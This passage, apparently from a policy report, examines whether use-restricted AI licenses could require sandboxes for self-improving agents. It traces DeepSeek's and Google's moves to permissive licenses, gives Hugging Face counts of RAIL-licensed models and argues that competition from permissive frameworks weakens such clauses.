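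The licensee could also sue first. MDY did, asking for a declaration that Glider was lawful, immediately after Blizzard's lawyer visited the home of MDY's owner and threatened to sue. A company that wanted to run a self-improving agent without a sandbox could do the same if the licensor threatened to sue.

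## DeepSeek: from a use-restricted license to the MIT License

A court can enforce a use restriction only if the license contains one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V2 and V3 language models under licenses with behavioral-use clauses, then switched to the MIT License for its R1 model in January 2025. Google made a similar change to the license for its Gemma models in 2026. Both companies said standard licenses are easier for developers to deal with.

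### What the old license restricted

DeepSeek (2023) explained in the preamble to its model license that it added use restrictions so it could enforce the license if people misused the model. The license works much like an OpenRAIL and has a similar flow-down clause.

The license has eleven restrictions. One forbids military use "in any way", and others forbid harassing people or spreading false information to harm them. None mentions self-modification or sandboxes, so someone could have used V3 in an unsafe self-improvement loop without breaking the license.

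The license treated other people's models as derivatives if they were trained on V3's output to perform similarly to V3, so anyone who distributed such a model had to pass on the restrictions. The restrictions didn't cover DeepSeek's code. The code for V2 and V3 was already under the MIT License, according to a post in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

DeepSeek also chose Chinese law and gave the courts of its home city, Hangzhou, exclusive jurisdiction over disputes, so the American rulings on conditions and covenants would probably have been of little use to it.

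### Why DeepSeek changed it

DeepSeek (2024) uploaded the restrictive license with V3 on December 26, 2024. Twenty-five days later, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 with both its code and its model under the MIT License. In the press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek explained that it had found that "non-standard open-source licenses may increase the cognitive burden on developers". It did not claim that the restrictions had failed or that it no longer worried about misuse.

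DeepSeek also wanted other people to build on its work. On the same day, it changed the terms of its online service to let customers train other models on the service's answers, and it published six smaller models trained on R1's output. Under the old license, an outside developer who made and shared a model like these would have had to pass on eleven restrictions, but under the MIT License they only have to include the copyright and license notices.

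Even developers who favor use restrictions have found custom licenses difficult. For their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under responsible AI licenses. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another said that people have trouble telling licenses apart. Four interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but these developers had chosen restrictions, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

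DeepSeek has continued to use the MIT License for its newer models. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that V4.1-Flash was released under MIT in September 2026. DeepSeek lists the same license for a later version, V4.1-Flash-1017.

DeepSeek still has separate terms for its hosted service. The "Acceptable Use Policy" section of the V4 model card refers customers of that service to those terms, but lists only the MIT License for people who download the model. DeepSeek therefore kept its rules for the hosted service, where it can see users' requests, and dropped the rules for downloaded models, which it was least able to enforce.

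### Gemma, Llama and limits based on revenue

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to the older Gemma models. They require users to avoid a list of prohibited uses, pass the restrictions on, and delete every copy if Google ends the license after a breach.

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, the first Gemma models under the Apache 2.0 license. Google said in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had made over 100,000 variants of the earlier models. Those variants keep the old restrictions, but developers can avoid them by starting again from Gemma 4.

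Meta still restricts how people can use its popular Llama models. In April 2025, when Llama faced strong competition from Gemma, DeepSeek and others, Willison commented that its license could be "the deciding factor for using something else" (*7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Willison, 2026). This is one developer's opinion and doesn't show how many users Meta lost.

It is less clear whether Meta's newer models have similar restrictions. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, doesn't make clear whether the conditions in the title limit what users may do. Chen also reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training. This training can affect what the model does whether or not the user reads the license, although someone with a downloaded copy can train it further.

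Not all developers have moved away from use restrictions. Stable Diffusion began under a RAIL, switched to an open-source license and then returned to a RAIL, according to McDuff and colleagues. They think such changes show that developers care about how people use their models but are unsure about clauses that no court has tested.

Some developers still write custom licenses to protect their income. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a license with a revenue threshold. A business that offers models as a service needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. The French company Mistral set a stricter rule for Devstral 2, which companies may not use if their monthly revenue exceeds $20 million.

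Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, so the custom license had not driven every business away. Moonshot has a financial reason to accept the inconvenience of a custom license, and large hosting companies are easy to find. A developer who requires a sandbox has no such financial reason, and the users who must comply are harder to find.

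### How many models have use restrictions

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 41,700 RAIL-licensed repositories on Hugging Face. That was 24.0% of the 174,163 model repositories that had a license, up from 1% in September 2022. Image generators were the most common type of model with these licenses. The researchers attribute this to Stable Diffusion's use of a RAIL license.

The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues covered 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had a license. RAILs accounted for 12.1% and open-source licenses for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million would exceed the number that had a license.

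| Date of study | Models counted as restricted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 41,700 under RAILs | 174,163 with a license | 24.0% |
| January 2024 | 45,266 under RAILs or the Llama 2 license | 174,163 with a license | 26.0% |
| 2025 | Roughly 78,000 under RAILs | Almost 650,000 with a license | 12.1% |
| 2025 | Roughly 78,000 under RAILs | 1.7 million in total | About 4.6% |

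The number of RAIL-licensed models nearly doubled, but their share fell because the number of models with other licenses grew much faster. The researchers can therefore correctly describe adoption as increasing.

The two studies may also define a RAIL differently. The 2024 study counted the Llama 2 license separately, although it also has behavioral-use clauses. The 2025 paper uses "RAIL" for any license with such clauses. If its count of models follows that definition, the share fell from 26.0%, not 24.0%.

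Even studies from the same year can define license categories differently. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 figure of 19.0% for machine-learning licenses on Hugging Face is based on a category that wasn't designed to match McDuff's, so the gap between 19.0% and 12.1% doesn't show a change in what developers chose.

These percentages don't measure how much people use the models, because a model that nobody downloads counts as much as one with millions of users. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs ranked second by number of repositories but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. Both studies counted models on Hugging Face, so they provide little evidence about agent scaffolds, which developers usually publish on GitHub.

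### Restrictions on source code

McDuff and colleagues counted 308 licenses, excluding obvious tests, that people created with the RAIL license generator in the 14 months after its launch in March 2024. Nearly half covered source code, which is some evidence that developers want to restrict code. The most popular type of license allowed research use only, which would keep a company from using an agent commercially but would not stop a careless researcher.

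Users chose the fewest optional restrictions when they licensed source code. The generator has no option to require a sandbox, so a developer who wanted that rule would have had to write it separately.

These 308 licenses are a small sample from people who were looking for a RAIL. Some of them may never have published the project they had in mind. The study shows that a few hundred people were interested in custom restrictions and that many wanted to cover code, but not what share of all programmers would agree.

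IEEE 2840, a standard for responsible AI licenses (RAILs), could spread common wording beyond the generator's users. McDuff and colleagues expect it to make licenses more consistent and easier to track. It might also reduce the burden DeepSeek complained about, because a lawyer who had studied the standard clauses once could recognize them in the next project. But standard wording would not make a RAIL open source, so institutions that accept only open-source licenses would still refuse the code.

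### One restricted framework among many

Agent frameworks, which give developers a scaffold to build on, compete with many permissively licensed alternatives. All 30 popular agent repositories in the *AgentStripes* sample used the MIT or Apache 2.0 license, so a use-restricted license would have made any of them an exception.

Suppose 900 people want to run a self-improving agent without a sandbox, and they are split evenly among 30 equally good frameworks. If one framework adds a license clause requiring a sandbox, the 870 people who use the other frameworks never encounter it. If 27 of that framework's 30 users then switch to another one, the clause can affect at most three people, who may ignore it.

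If 29 frameworks add the clause, it applies to 870 of the 900 users, but all 870 can still move to the last permissive framework. The numbers are invented, and real users would not all switch so easily, but a single good alternative can still undo much of what the other 29 developers tried to achieve.

A restriction matters more when switching is hard. A company that has built its products around one framework might accept a sandbox clause to avoid rewriting them. Users might also stay with an agent that was far better than its rivals, even if they disliked its license. But such a lead may not last long. Within about a year of the Darwin Gödel Machine's release, other researchers had used its code to build a more efficient system.

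The clause is meant for the people most likely to switch to another agent. A university that already uses a sandbox loses little by accepting the clause, while someone who wants to run the agent on an open network has a reason to choose one without it. Many users might therefore accept the new license without any reduction in unsafe experiments.

Competition among models weakens the clause further. Someone who switches from a restricted framework to a permissive one can use it with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash or Gemma 4, and neither model's license would restrict the experiment.

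### What coordinated adoption would require

Developers of the leading frameworks would have to add similar clauses at about the same time, and developers in different countries would need to take part. They would also have to keep improving their restricted versions, so that people had a reason to give up the last permissive release.

Each developer would have a reason to stay out of such an agreement. A developer who kept the MIT License could advertise its simplicity and attract users from all the other frameworks. Someone outside the group would therefore need to make the restrictions worth adopting, perhaps by funding restricted projects or preferring them when buying software.

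A few institutions have begun to support use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues mention a RAIL that researchers can use when they publish at conferences run by AAAI, a major AI association. They also report that a French government center that advises on digital regulation prefers open models whose licenses forbid unethical use. But an optional license and a stated preference don't give a framework's developer much reason to risk losing users. A conference that required a sandbox clause for self-improving agents would have more influence, at least over researchers who wanted to publish there.

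The participating developers could easily check one another's licenses, because anyone can search for them on GitHub and Hugging Face. They would have much more trouble checking whether their users complied. McDuff and colleagues consider the existing tools for this badly inadequate and suggest a public forum where people could report violations. The forum would help only when other people could see an experiment.

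The researchers think that without better tools, developers may instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. The developer of an agent framework could similarly write code that prevents the self-improvement loop from starting outside a sandbox. Anyone allowed to modify the framework could remove that check, though this would take more effort than ignoring a license.
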